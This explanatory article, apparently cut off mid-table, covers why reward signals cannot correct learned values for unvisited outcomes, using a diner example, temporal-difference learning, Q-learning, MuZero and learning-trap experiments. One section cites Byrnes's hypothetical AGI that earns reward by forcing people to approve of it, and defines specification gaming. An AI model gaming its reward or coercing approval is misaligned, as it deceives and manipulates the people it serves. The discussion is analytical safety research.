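# Why a fixed reward signal cannot correct values for never-experienced outcomes

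## What are reward and learned value?

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. Nobody shows the learner the correct action. The reward only grades what has just happened, and from many rewards the learner builds estimates of how much reward lies ahead in each situation. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, psychologists drew the first versions of the theory from experiments on animals, and computer scientists turned them into algorithms in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found cells in the midbrain whose firing closely resembled one of the theory's central quantities.

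A learner receives rewards only for events that have happened to it. It still needs to estimate the value of things it has not experienced, which it does by generalizing from familiar ones. It is harder than it looks to say whether later rewards can correct such an estimate, partly because people use the word "like" for several different quantities, as when someone says she likes a restaurant.

### What "liking a restaurant" can mean

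Suppose a woman moves to a new town and eats out every Friday. After a few months she knows the noodle bar and the fried-chicken shop well, but she has never tried the Ethiopian restaurant.

Her **reward function** is the rule that assigns a number to how good each experience was. Sweetness, fat and a full stomach raise the number; nausea and a burnt tongue lower it. She did not choose this rule and cannot change it by deciding to enjoy a food she dislikes, so theorists treat the reward function as part of the learner's surroundings, even when it is inside the learner's head. In a chess program, the programmer writes the rule, typically 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

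The **reward signal** consists of the numbers she receives, so it covers only the meals she has eaten, whereas the reward function covers every meal she could eat. The function might give dinner at the Ethiopian restaurant a 9, based on the food and her palate, but she has never received that 9 because she has never eaten there.

**Learned value** is her current estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, an action or an outcome, whereas reward is what she receives in the present moment. Reaching the doorway of the noodle bar doesn't feed her, but the doorway has a high value for her because noodles usually follow. She bases her choices on these estimates, which can be wrong.

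Her **world model** is what she knows about which events follow from which, as distinct from how good they are: the noodle bar closes on Mondays, the number 14 bus crosses the river. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, illustrates the difference with geography. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has updated a world model and wants exactly what he wanted before. The new fact can still change what he does, since decisions depend on expected consequences as well as on desires. In the same way the diner may go to the noodle bar more often after learning of a shortcut, without liking it any better. Animals, too, learn facts of this type with no reward at stake. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work by the psychologist Edward Tolman and others in which animals picked up associations between neutral events during free exploration and used them later.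 (Engineers often build a prediction of reward into their models as well. That prediction is an estimate learned from past rewards, so it belongs with learned value.)

### How a prediction error changes a value

The simplest method for learning values step by step is temporal-difference learning. Each time the learner moves from one state to the next, it adjusts the value of the state it has just left:

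V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The expression in square brackets is the **prediction error**, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. The learner adds a fraction of that error to its old estimate. The table lists each symbol with figures from one Friday at the noodle bar.

| Symbol | Meaning | This Friday |
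|---|---|---|
| s | the state the learner has just left | standing at the door |
| s′ | the state it has moved into | seated, with the bowl on the table |
| V(s) | learned value of s before the update | 4 |
| V(s′) | learned value of s′ | 6 |
| r | reward received on the way from s to s′ | −1, for a tedious queue |
| γ (gamma) | discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much reward one step further off counts now | 0.9 |
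| α (alpha) | learning rate, from 0 to 1: the share of the error that goes into the new estimate | 0.5 |

The reward plus the discounted value of the table is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. At the door she had expected 4, so the prediction error is 0.4. Half of that is added to the value of the door, which rises from 4 to 4.2. The value rises even though she has not eaten yet and her only reward so far was negative, because sitting down to a full bowl is better than her estimate at the door implied. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) gives the intuition that when value jumps, the earlier states were undervalued to the extent that the jump was predictable.

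Then she eats, and the meal brings a reward of 8. The evening ends there, so V(s′) is 0. The error is 8 − 6 = 2, and the value of the table rises to 7. Next Friday, after the same queue, the calculation at the door gives −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. This is more than the expected 4.2, so the value of the door rises to 4.75 because of the previous week's good meal. Over many repetitions, value spreads backward in this way from rewards to the events that come before them, so a learner can come to seek out things that are many steps away from any reward.

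If every queue costs 1 and every bowl brings 8, her estimates settle at 8 for the table and 6.2 for the door. The errors are then zero, so the estimates stop changing, however much she enjoys the food. She learns only from the part of the reward she did not expect. Dudhabhate and Costa trace this idea to an experiment by Leon Kamin in the 1960s. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside the old one. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, although the same outcome followed it every time.

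The figures 8 and 6.2 are true values. The true value of a state is the average total reward that follows it, with a reward one step further off multiplied by γ, two steps further off by γ², and so on. It depends on how the learner behaves afterward. If the diner always ordered the worst dish on the menu, the noodle bar would be worth less to her. Because the true value is an average, one bad bowl can move the estimate away from it for a while, especially with a learning rate as high as 0.5.

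None of these calculations includes a term for the Ethiopian restaurant. If she keeps a separate estimate for each restaurant, her estimate for this one stays at the initial value it got from generalization.

### Where brains are thought to hold these parts

Neuroscientists usually assign the reward function to innate circuits in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a region that monitors hunger, thirst and temperature. They place learned value in the striatum, deep in the forebrain, and in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The leading candidate for the prediction error is dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release across wide areas of the striatum and prefrontal cortex. The evidence for dopamine is the most direct. In the 1997 paper on macaques that Dudhabhate and Costa treat as the landmark, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine cells fired more at an unexpected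 reward and less when an expected one failed to arrive. A fully expected reward left their firing unchanged. When later experimenters stimulated dopamine cells in rats during a procedure like Kamin's, the rats did learn about the added cue.

This map is too simple. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that different parts of the rat striatum use different time horizons, which fits several discount factors better than one. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release also tracked prediction errors when rats were learning about cues with no value. Dopamine may therefore help to correct the world model as well as learned value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the standard theory substantially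 or to drop it. The update rule does not depend on which of these happens, because it describes a calculation without specifying which cells perform it.

### Two senses of "fixed"

Here, calling a reward function fixed mainly means that learning does not change it. Years of Friday dinners change the diner's estimates, but not the mechanism that scores each mouthful. A programmer may rewrite a program's reward function between training runs, but that change comes from outside the learning process.

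People also use "fixed" in a stronger sense, to mean that the same event always earns the same reward, such as 1 for every win at chess. The reward for food varies with the state of the body, but the rule that sets it can still be fixed in the first sense if that state is one of its inputs.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wrote down such a rule. They describe the body by a set of regulated quantities H, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or setpoint. The "drive" D(H) measures how far the body is from its setpoints. An outcome K shifts the body from H to H + K, and its reward is the resulting drop in drive:

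r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Under a fixed reward rule, the same bowl of noodles can produce different rewards depending on how hungry the diner is. Suppose a single quantity has a setpoint of 10, the drive is the square of the distance from it (one of the forms the model allows), and the bowl adds 5. A hungry diner who starts at 4 ends at 9, so her drive falls from 36 to 1 and the reward is the difference, 35. If she starts hungrier, at 2, her drive falls from 64 to 9 and the reward is 55. If she starts almost full, at 9, the bowl takes her 4 units past the setpoint, her drive rises from 1 to 16, and the reward is −15.

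A learner who stores one value for the noodle bar will therefore misjudge it whenever she is more or less hungry than on earlier visits. Keramati and Gutkin handle this by including the body's condition in the state s, so that "at the door, hungry" and "at the door, full" have separate values. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form of rule to model salt-deprived rats, which drink brine that they would otherwise avoid. Bodily state changes the reward an event produces, but it does not by itself add events to the signal. A hungry diner who has never crossed the river has still received no reward from the restaurant there.

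Human reward may not be perfectly fixed even in the first sense. Byrnes conjectures that compassion relies on a partly learned detector for other people. The detector would update only when someone is physically present, but could still trigger reward or displeasure at the mere thought of an absent person. If he is right, learning has shaped some of what functions as reward in adults. But this hypothesis about brain circuitry is much less secure than the evidence on food and salt.

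### Two standards of error

A learned value can be wrong by either of two standards. The first is the reward the thing would actually bring. If the diner values the Ethiopian restaurant at 2 and dinner there would bring a reward of 9, her estimate is off by 7, even if she never finds out. The second is what the learner's designer wants or, if the learner is a person, what that person wants on reflection.

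A value can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. She values the fried-chicken shop at 8 and gets a reward of 8 every time, so no prediction error remains. But her doctor has warned her about her arteries, and when she thinks it over, she would rather not want the chicken. Her value is exactly right by the reward standard but too high by her own considered standard. Conversely, Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. Smoking might well bring him a lot of reward, and if so, the low value he puts on it is wrong by the reward standard but right by his own.

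Prediction errors measure only the gap between expected and received reward, so more experience can close that gap while making things worse by the second standard. Byrnes raises this problem for a hypothetical "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, a machine of broad human-level ability that would learn its desires from a reward function. If that function includes human approval, the machine can score well by forcing people to approve. Earning high reward in a way the designer did not want is **specification gaming**. Byrnes argues that further learning pushes the machine toward it, because its desires come to fit the faulty function more closely. **Goal misgeneralization** is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that fitted the training rewards but was not the intended one. Byrnes attributes this failure to a lack of updating when the machine's desires needed it. He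 is discussing systems that nobody has built, so his essay supports the distinction but does not measure how often either failure occurs.

In people the two standards are less independent than in machines. Byrnes suggests that a person who reflects on a strange new possibility keeps consulting her innate reactions to it, so her reward function influences her judgment. A reader commented on the essay that culture and explicit reasoning supply much of human morality, and pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. Either way, an AI system's designer is separate from the system, and the designer's wishes affect what it learns only to the extent that its training conveys them.

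## Why can reward not settle the value of an outcome never reached?

The diner's estimate for the Ethiopian restaurant stayed where it began because no reward ever came from that restaurant. The general argument has four steps:

1. A learner taught by reward changes its values only in response to rewards it has received.
2. An outcome it has never reached has given it no reward.
3. The value of that outcome therefore comes from the learner's starting point and from generalization.
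4. Many sets of values fit the received rewards equally well and disagree about the unreached outcome, so those rewards cannot show which set is right.

Suppose two towns are identical except that dinner at the Ethiopian restaurant would bring a diner a reward of 9 in one and −9 in the other. She cannot see, smell or hear any difference between the two restaurants. As long as she never eats there, she receives the same rewards in both towns, makes the same updates and ends with the same estimate of the dinner's value. That estimate is wrong by at least 9 in one of the towns. A better learning method would not help her, because it would also have the same inputs in both towns.

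The example assumes that reward is the diner's only source of information. A menu in the window or a neighbor's opinion could let the diner distinguish the towns, so the argument applies only to what the diner can learn from reward.

### A table with one entry for each choice

The argument is easiest to check for a learner that keeps a separate number for each choice. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works in this way. Its table has an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and choosing as well as possible afterward. After each step the learner revises one entry:

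Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The symbols mean the same as before, and "max" picks the action b with the highest entry in the new state s′. Each update changes only one entry, and a set of course notes, also titled *Q-Learning*, describes the others as frozen.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state an infinite number of times. This requirement follows from a condition on the learning rates. Each entry's rates must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can correct any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation averages out. A rate of 1/k on the k-th visit satisfies both conditions, but a finite number of visits cannot produce an infinite sum. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the requirement may look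 strong, but add that no method could guarantee the best behavior under a weaker one when rewards and transitions are random, because any finite run of experience may be unrepresentative.

Their proof uses a card game that also shows what happens to an entry without visits. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state of one step the learner has taken. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card lists the table's initial values. To value an action in a given state, the player finds the newest card that records that action in that state, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from the next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for an earlier match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value listed there for the current state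 and action, and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan show that the highest expected discounted score in this game equals the learner's current table entry. If the learner has never tried the action, no card matches, so the player always reaches the bottom of the deck and scores the initial value. With α fixed at 0.5, the initial value has a weight of 1/2 in an entry after one visit and 1/32 after five. Without any visits, the entry remains equal to the initial value, however many cards the deck contains.

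### Shared weights

A table with a separate value for each situation is impractical for chess or ordinary life, because most situations never occur twice. Practical learners instead compute values from features of the situation, using adjustable numbers called weights. Different situations share the same weights, so a reward in one changes the estimates for others. Rewards from other restaurants can therefore change the estimate for the Ethiopian restaurant the learner has never tried, but they can't settle whether that estimate is correct.

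Suppose the diner values a meal by two features: x₁ is 1 if the food is spicy and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it contains noodles and 0 otherwise. Her value for a meal is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The noodle bar serves spicy noodles, so its features are (1, 1), and its reward is 1. An evening of plain toast at home has features (0, 0) and a reward of 0. The Ethiopian restaurant serves spicy food without noodles, so its features are (1, 0) and her value for it is w₁.

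Toast has a value of 0 whatever the weights are, so she learns nothing about them from eating it. The noodle bar requires that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) satisfy this, but so do (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−9, 10). They give the Ethiopian restaurant values of 0.5, 1, 0 and −9, respectively.

Which of them she reaches depends on how she learns. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. At the noodle bar both features are 1, so both weights move by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. The table shows two learners who take steps of 0.25 times the error.

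| Updates at the noodle bar | Weights from a start at (0, 0) | Weights from a start at (0.8, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.2) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.9, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.95, −0.05) |
| 3 | (0.4375, 0.4375) | (0.975, −0.025) |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

Both learners end with no prediction error, yet one values the Ethiopian restaurant at 0.5 and the other at 1. If the weights start with a difference of d, w₁ ends at (1 + d)/2, so the starting weights can give the untried restaurant any value. The reward that dinner there would bring does not affect the result.

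The same thing happens in every linear model with more weights than its data can determine. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction at right angles to the data, so it ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that suitable starting weights can lead to any chosen solution. A designer can reduce the influence of the starting weights by penalizing large weights, which in this example pulls both learners toward 0.5. But then the value comes from the designer's choice of penalty, since neither learner has eaten at the restaurant.

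Sharing weights does mean that an untried value keeps changing. Suppose the noodle bar's cook leaves and its reward drops to 0.6. A learner at (0.5, 0.5) lowers both weights by 0.2, and her value for the Ethiopian restaurant falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although nothing about that restaurant has changed. The new value may be closer to the truth or further from it, because the error that caused the change was about the noodle bar.

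Researchers measure this spillover with the neural tangent kernel, which *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines for a pair of situations. For each weight, the kernel multiplies the effect of a small change in that weight on one value by its effect on the other, then adds up the products. The kernel is 1 between the noodle bar and the Ethiopian restaurant, and 2 between the noodle bar and itself, so half of every change in the noodle bar's value carries over to the Ethiopian restaurant. The kernel is 0 between two entries of a lookup table, but usually not 0 in neural networks. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that an action's value typically changes even when the action is missing from the batch of experience used for the update. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*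 (2019) identifies this kind of generalization as one root cause of value estimates that grow without limit.

Large networks that fit the same data equally well can also disagree elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared predictors that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They did equally well on data like their training data but behaved differently on tests of other conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data while making different predictions elsewhere. Both papers study predictors in general rather than learners trained by reward, but a value function is also a predictor.

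Even visiting an outcome does not always correct its value when estimates share weights. Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee covers only lookup tables. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) describes "corrective feedback", in which a learner acts on a mistaken value and thereby collects the data that corrects it. The paper shows that Q-learning does not reliably get this benefit, because it updates estimates toward other estimates, and that training on the learner's own experience can leave errors in place.

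### The objection from planning

The best objection to the argument is that a learner may not need reward from an outcome if it can work out which action leads there and how good the outcome would be. A chess player, for example, can see that a move would lose the queen and reject it without ever playing it. The objection succeeds for some learners.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is an exception to the premise that a reward can come only from an outcome that has happened. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was given the complete rules of chess and trained on 44 million games against itself, starting from random play. Before each training move, it simulated 800 continuations, using the rules to work out each new position and recognize the end of a game. Whenever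 a simulation reached the end, the rules determined the true result. AlphaZero can therefore score a checkmate correctly even if that checkmate has never occurred in any of its games.

AlphaZero can find the result of a line of play it has never tried only if its search reaches the end of the game. When a simulation stops before then, AlphaZero relies on the value its neural network has learned from earlier games.

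DeepMind's later program MuZero plans much as AlphaZero does, but without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its network, which has three parts. One turns the observed board or screen into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward after a possible action, and the third predicts the value and the best move. The reward predictions are trained on rewards the program has observed. When a simulated game passes its end, AlphaZero takes the score from the rules, whereas MuZero uses whatever its network predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the model used for search as the key difference between the two programs, and warns that a learned model can be biased.

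In the example of the two towns, a diner who could run her true reward function on an imagined dinner would get 9 in one town and −9 in the other. A diner who has learned to predict reward from past meals would make the same prediction in both. Planning can still help her combine facts she learned separately to find a better route to a meal she already likes. But her prediction for the unfamiliar meal is a generalization from past meals, and imagining the meal repeatedly does not test it.

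In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate such predictions are for unfamiliar behavior. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From sampled states, they listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the task, and compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better strategies that the same agents learned later.

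He and colleagues then let the agents search freely, without the learned preferences that normally steer MuZero toward familiar moves. Free search balanced the pole well with the true model but did much worse with the learned one. In the spacecraft task and Breakout, free search with the learned model failed completely. The experiment does not isolate errors about reward, because the learned model also made wrong predictions about what happens next, and the agent may already have tried some of the sequences it was unlikely to choose. But it does show that planning does not correct these errors if the agent plans with a model learned from limited experience.

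A planner must also predict consequences correctly. If the diner imagines injera, the sour flatbread served with Ethiopian food, as a sweet pancake, then even with perfect access to her own reward function, she would be scoring a sweet pancake. Games are unusual in providing both a known reward function and known rules for predicting consequences. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants generally lack a known set of rules to plan with. And when a reward depends on whether a customer is pleased, a program has no formula for calculating it in an imagined case and can only predict the customer's reaction.

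### Four kinds of missing experience

The diner has never eaten at the Ethiopian restaurant, but she could next Friday. One dinner could settle its value if the reward there were always the same, but she would need several if the cooking varied. The values of other outcomes go uncorrected for different reasons, and some need a different remedy.

She may have experienced an outcome once and avoided it since. Suppose she expected a reward of 5 from a curry house but got −1 on a bad evening there. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate drops to 2. Unlike her estimate for the Ethiopian restaurant, this one reflects a real reward, but one evening is a poor sample. If the usual reward is 7, more visits would raise her estimate, but the low estimate can persist because it leads her to eat elsewhere.

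Some outcomes are fatal or irreversible. A person who eats a deadly mushroom cannot use what she learns from any reward she receives before she dies. A person who permanently loses her sense of smell can correct her value for the choice that caused the loss, but only after it is too late to prevent it. Programs in simulators avoid this problem because a programmer can return them to any state as often as necessary. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows this, since it does not require an episode to start where the previous one ended. AlphaZero could lose millions of games and still start each new one with a full set of pieces. Animals, and robots working outside simulators, cannot rely on being reset after a mistake.

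Finally, an outcome may involve something that the reward function cannot detect. Suppose old pipes put lead into the noodle bar's broth, but too little to taste. The diner eats there every Friday, gets her usual reward of 8, and still values the place at 8. As with the fried chicken, her value correctly predicts reward but is far too high by her own considered standard, and further visits will only confirm it. She could learn about the Ethiopian restaurant's food by eating there, but to find the lead she needs to have the water tested.

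Byrnes separates these problems for artificial learners in *The alignment problem*, part of his introduction to brain-like AI safety. He uses "outer alignment" for a reward function that agrees with what the designer wants, and "inner alignment" for a value function that correctly estimates what the reward function would give. In the case of the lead, the reward function itself is inadequate. In the other cases, it might score the outcome correctly if the learner could reach that outcome safely and often enough.

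### The claim in its defensible form

Rewards from one outcome can sometimes determine the value of another. Suppose the diner tries a mild noodle soup, with features (0, 1), and receives a reward of 0.3. Then w₂ must be 0.3, and since the weights add up to 1, w₁ must be 0.7. Every learner who uses her formula and fits all her meals will value the Ethiopian restaurant at 0.7 without having eaten there, whatever weights the learner started with.

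That value is right if spice and noodles contribute separately to her enjoyment, as the formula assumes. If spicy food is much better without noodles, the true reward might be 1.1, and all the rewards she has received would still fit her formula perfectly. She can use her reward from the soup to correct her value for the restaurant only by relying on this assumption, which she has not tested at the restaurant.

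Such assumptions sometimes work very well. MuZero, which had to predict rewards that AlphaZero could look up, matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero's learned model of Go remained as useful as the true rules in searches about a hundred times longer than those it had trained on. Longer searches helped much less in Atari games, which they tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. Go has the same simple rules in every position, and MuZero played a huge number of games, so many of the positions in its searches probably resembled ones from those games.

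If a learner has neither reached an outcome nor been able to run its true reward function on it, the rewards it has received cannot by themselves correct its value for that outcome. That value may already be right, however, if the learner generalized well.

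## Why do wrong values survive when they cause avoidance?

After one bad evening, the diner values the curry house at 2, although the usual reward there is 7, and she now eats elsewhere. Because she doesn't go back, she gets no new rewards there that could correct her estimate. If she had instead valued it at 12, more than the 8 she gets at the noodle bar, she would have gone back, received about 7 and lowered her estimate.

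Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the **hot stove effect**, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterward avoids cold ones too. They showed that a learner can avoid risk and novelty without disliking either. It only has to repeat what has worked so far, because it then drops any option that looks worse at first than it really is. People and organizations often seem to dislike risk and novelty, which observers usually attribute to temperament or culture. The diner preserves her low opinion of the curry house without intending to, whereas Byrnes avoids cigarettes specifically to keep his desires from changing.

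### A good option that most learners abandon

Suppose a food truck gives the diner a reward of +3 or −1 with equal chance, so the average is +1. Staying at home gives her 0. She goes to the truck every night until the average of her rewards there falls below 0, and then she stays at home for good.

Let q be the chance that she ever stops. Her average is below 0 exactly when her running total is below 0, so it is enough to follow the total. On the first night she gets −1 with probability 0.5 and stops. Otherwise her total is 3, and she stops only if it later falls to −1, which is four points lower. The total never drops by more than one point at a time, so it must pass through 2, 1 and 0 on the way. Each of these one-point falls has the same chance of ever happening as the original fall from 0 to −1, which is q, and the four falls are independent. Therefore

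q = 0.5 + 0.5q⁴

The equation's only solutions from 0 to 1 are q = 1 and q ≈ 0.544. Her total rises by one point a night on average and may never come back down, so q must be less than 1. About 54% of diners who follow this rule therefore give up the better option permanently.

Her total can first reach −1 only after 1, 5, 9, 13 visits, and so on. The table shows how early most of the damage happens.

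| Visits to the truck | Chance that she has stopped by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 53.1% |
| 9 | 53.9% |
| 13 | 54.2% |
| No limit | 54.4% |

About 92% of the diners who stop do so after a single bad night, with an estimate of −1. The others who stop also have estimates below 0. For diners who never stop, the average approaches the true value of +1. In the long run, diners either value the truck correctly or value it too low.

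Now suppose the truck is bad, with rewards of +1 or −3. A lucky start may bring the diner back for a while, but her total falls by an average of one point a night, so she is certain to stop eventually. The same rule also makes her reject a good truck more than half the time.

She could protect herself by visiting each truck ten times before judging it. The good truck would then leave her with a negative total only if two or fewer of the ten nights were good, which has a probability of 5.5%. But she would lose 10 points on average over ten visits to the bad truck, whereas under her original rule she can never lose more than 3. Quitting early is therefore a reasonable way to limit losses, even though it produces false beliefs.

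### Going less often

Many learners cut back on an option without dropping it. An animal that prefers one plant still comes across others while searching, and a firm that prefers graduates of one university may hire a few from elsewhere. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains in such cases.

In his main example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice. If those two payoffs average more than 0, she samples it ten more times; otherwise, she samples it once more. The average of all the payoffs she has seen is negative in 58.7% of cases and has an expected value of −0.141.

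Later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If her first two payoffs average +1, they total 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so her expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, she takes only one more sample, and her expected final average is −2/3.

For a true mean u, a first sample of size k with average x̄, and a second sample of size n, Denrell's argument gives

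expected final average − u = k × Cov(x̄, 1/(k + n))

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If a better start leads to more sampling, 1/(k + n) falls as x̄ rises, so the expected average is too low for any distribution of payoffs. A learner who sampled more after a bad start would have the opposite bias. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and disappears as the number of samples increases. Denrell also proved that the expected estimate is too low for learners who move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff, as the diner does with her learning rate of 0.5.

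Wrong values can survive even when the learner takes into account how few samples she has. A Bayesian learner does this by starting with a probability distribution for how good options tend to be, called a prior, and revising it by the rules of probability, so a small sample changes her belief less than a large one. Denrell gave such learners options whose true means came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they followed the same sampling rule as before. When the individual payoffs had a variance of 5, 57.7% of the learners finished with a belief below 0, although they all knew that only half of the options had a mean below 0.

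Across all the Bayesian learners, however, the average belief was exactly 0. There were more pessimists than optimists, but the pessimists held milder beliefs because they had less evidence. The optimists had taken more samples, so their beliefs had moved further from the prior. Each learner's belief was correct given its evidence, so these learners needed more samples rather than better reasoning.

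People probably do worse than the Bayesians. *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information* reports two experiments in which people's goals affected when they stopped sampling, so a sample's average was correlated with its size. Participants with different goals then drew different conclusions about the same source of payoffs.

Denrell lists several patterns outside the laboratory that the effect could explain. People who wrongly distrust others avoid them, so they do not find out they were wrong. Bad online reviews last longer than good ones because consumers avoid badly reviewed products and so write fewer new reviews of them. Executives' past experiences appear to influence how much risk they take. These patterns fit the theory, but each could have other causes. For example, an executive who becomes cautious after a bad year may have learned something true.

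Researchers disagree about the laboratory evidence for the simplest version of this effect. Denrell considers the evidence good, but *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) calls the effect surprisingly difficult to produce with a single option whose payoff varies. One reason may be that people value information and keep sampling longer than the diner in the food truck example.

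The asymmetry also has limits. *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* (Harris, Fiedler and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which participants first saw evidence that made one option look more rewarding. When they could choose freely, they kept favoring that option if most outcomes were good, but not if most were bad. A learner who keeps getting good outcomes has little reason to check the other options, so she can neglect one without ever having had a bad experience of it.

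Some overvalued options survive because their harm never reaches the reward signal. In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) describe gannets that learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish. The discards are easy food for the adults but unsuitable for their chicks. A gannet that follows a boat gets a meal, so it cannot learn to stop from its own rewards, just as the diner cannot learn from hers about the lead in the broth.

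### Traps without bad luck

The diner misjudges the food truck because its rewards vary. A learner can also acquire a lasting false belief when each option always gives the same reward, if it generalizes too broadly from a bad outcome. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a **learning trap** as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience.

Their 2015 experiment shows how this happens. They recruited 101 people online to play beekeepers. The players saw cartoon bees that differed in their legs, wings, body pattern and antennae. Only two of these features mattered, and one combination of them marked a dangerous bee. For one player, the dangerous bees might be those with two legs and single wings. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. Each player saw all 16 kinds of bee four times.

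Suppose this player gets stung and concludes that two-legged bees are dangerous. She avoids all of them, including the friendly ones with double wings. She never sees those bees give honey, so she keeps her rule. Half of the two-legged bees are dangerous, so harvesting from all of them would lose her an average of 4 cents each time. She is right to avoid them as long as she looks only at legs. To do better, she must both approach some two-legged bees and notice their wings.

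Half of the players saw the result only when they approached a bee. The others also saw what they would have earned from the bees they avoided. In a final test without feedback, players who had seen every result chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own approaches. The players with partial feedback also followed a one-feature rule more closely, on 83% of trials compared with 74%, so their mistakes were not just random. On average, they estimated that 35.8% of bees were dangerous, while the other group estimated 28.2%. The true share was 25%. The difference in estimates was only marginally significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in money earned.

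In the first 16 trials, the players with limited feedback approached more bees than the others did, apparently because approaching was their only way to learn. By the end they approached fewer of the friendly bees than the others did, and their early exploration suggests that this wasn't from a lack of curiosity.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the game with a computer model that learns which features to attend to. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected bees, so a shortage of information alone was not the cause. When the experimenters switched off its ability to shift attention between features, the model also came close to the best possible score, though more slowly. Shifting attention did help the model when it received full feedback. A habit that speeds up learning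 when all results are visible can therefore do harm when the learner's choices determine which results it sees.

In 2004 Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook published a similar experiment with a game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one raised or lowered the player's energy. Players learned a bean's effect only by eating it. They learned the harmful beans better than the good ones, because a player who mistook a good bean for a harmful one didn't eat it and so never discovered the mistake. Rich and Gureckis point out that these players, like the participants in their own experiment, came to believe that their surroundings were worse than they really were.

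The bee result seems robust. Ostrowski and colleagues (2023) successfully repeated the first experiment in the 2018 paper and found an effect of similar size, according to FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a database of replications. Larger samples also show how much early experience matters. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) had 456 people play a three-feature version in which they gained 1 point for a friendly bee and lost 3 for a dangerous one. The study varied the feedback and the order of the first 24 bees.

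In the order meant to promote the trap, players repeatedly met dangerous bees before they had seen every friendly combination, so one feature seemed to explain the danger. In the order meant to prevent the trap, they saw every friendly combination first. The table gives the share of players who followed each rule in a final test. The remaining players followed neither rule consistently.

| Feedback | Order of early bees | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature trap |
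|---|---|---|---|
| On all bees | Random | 72% | 5.3% |
| On all bees | Meant to promote the trap | 72% | 8% |
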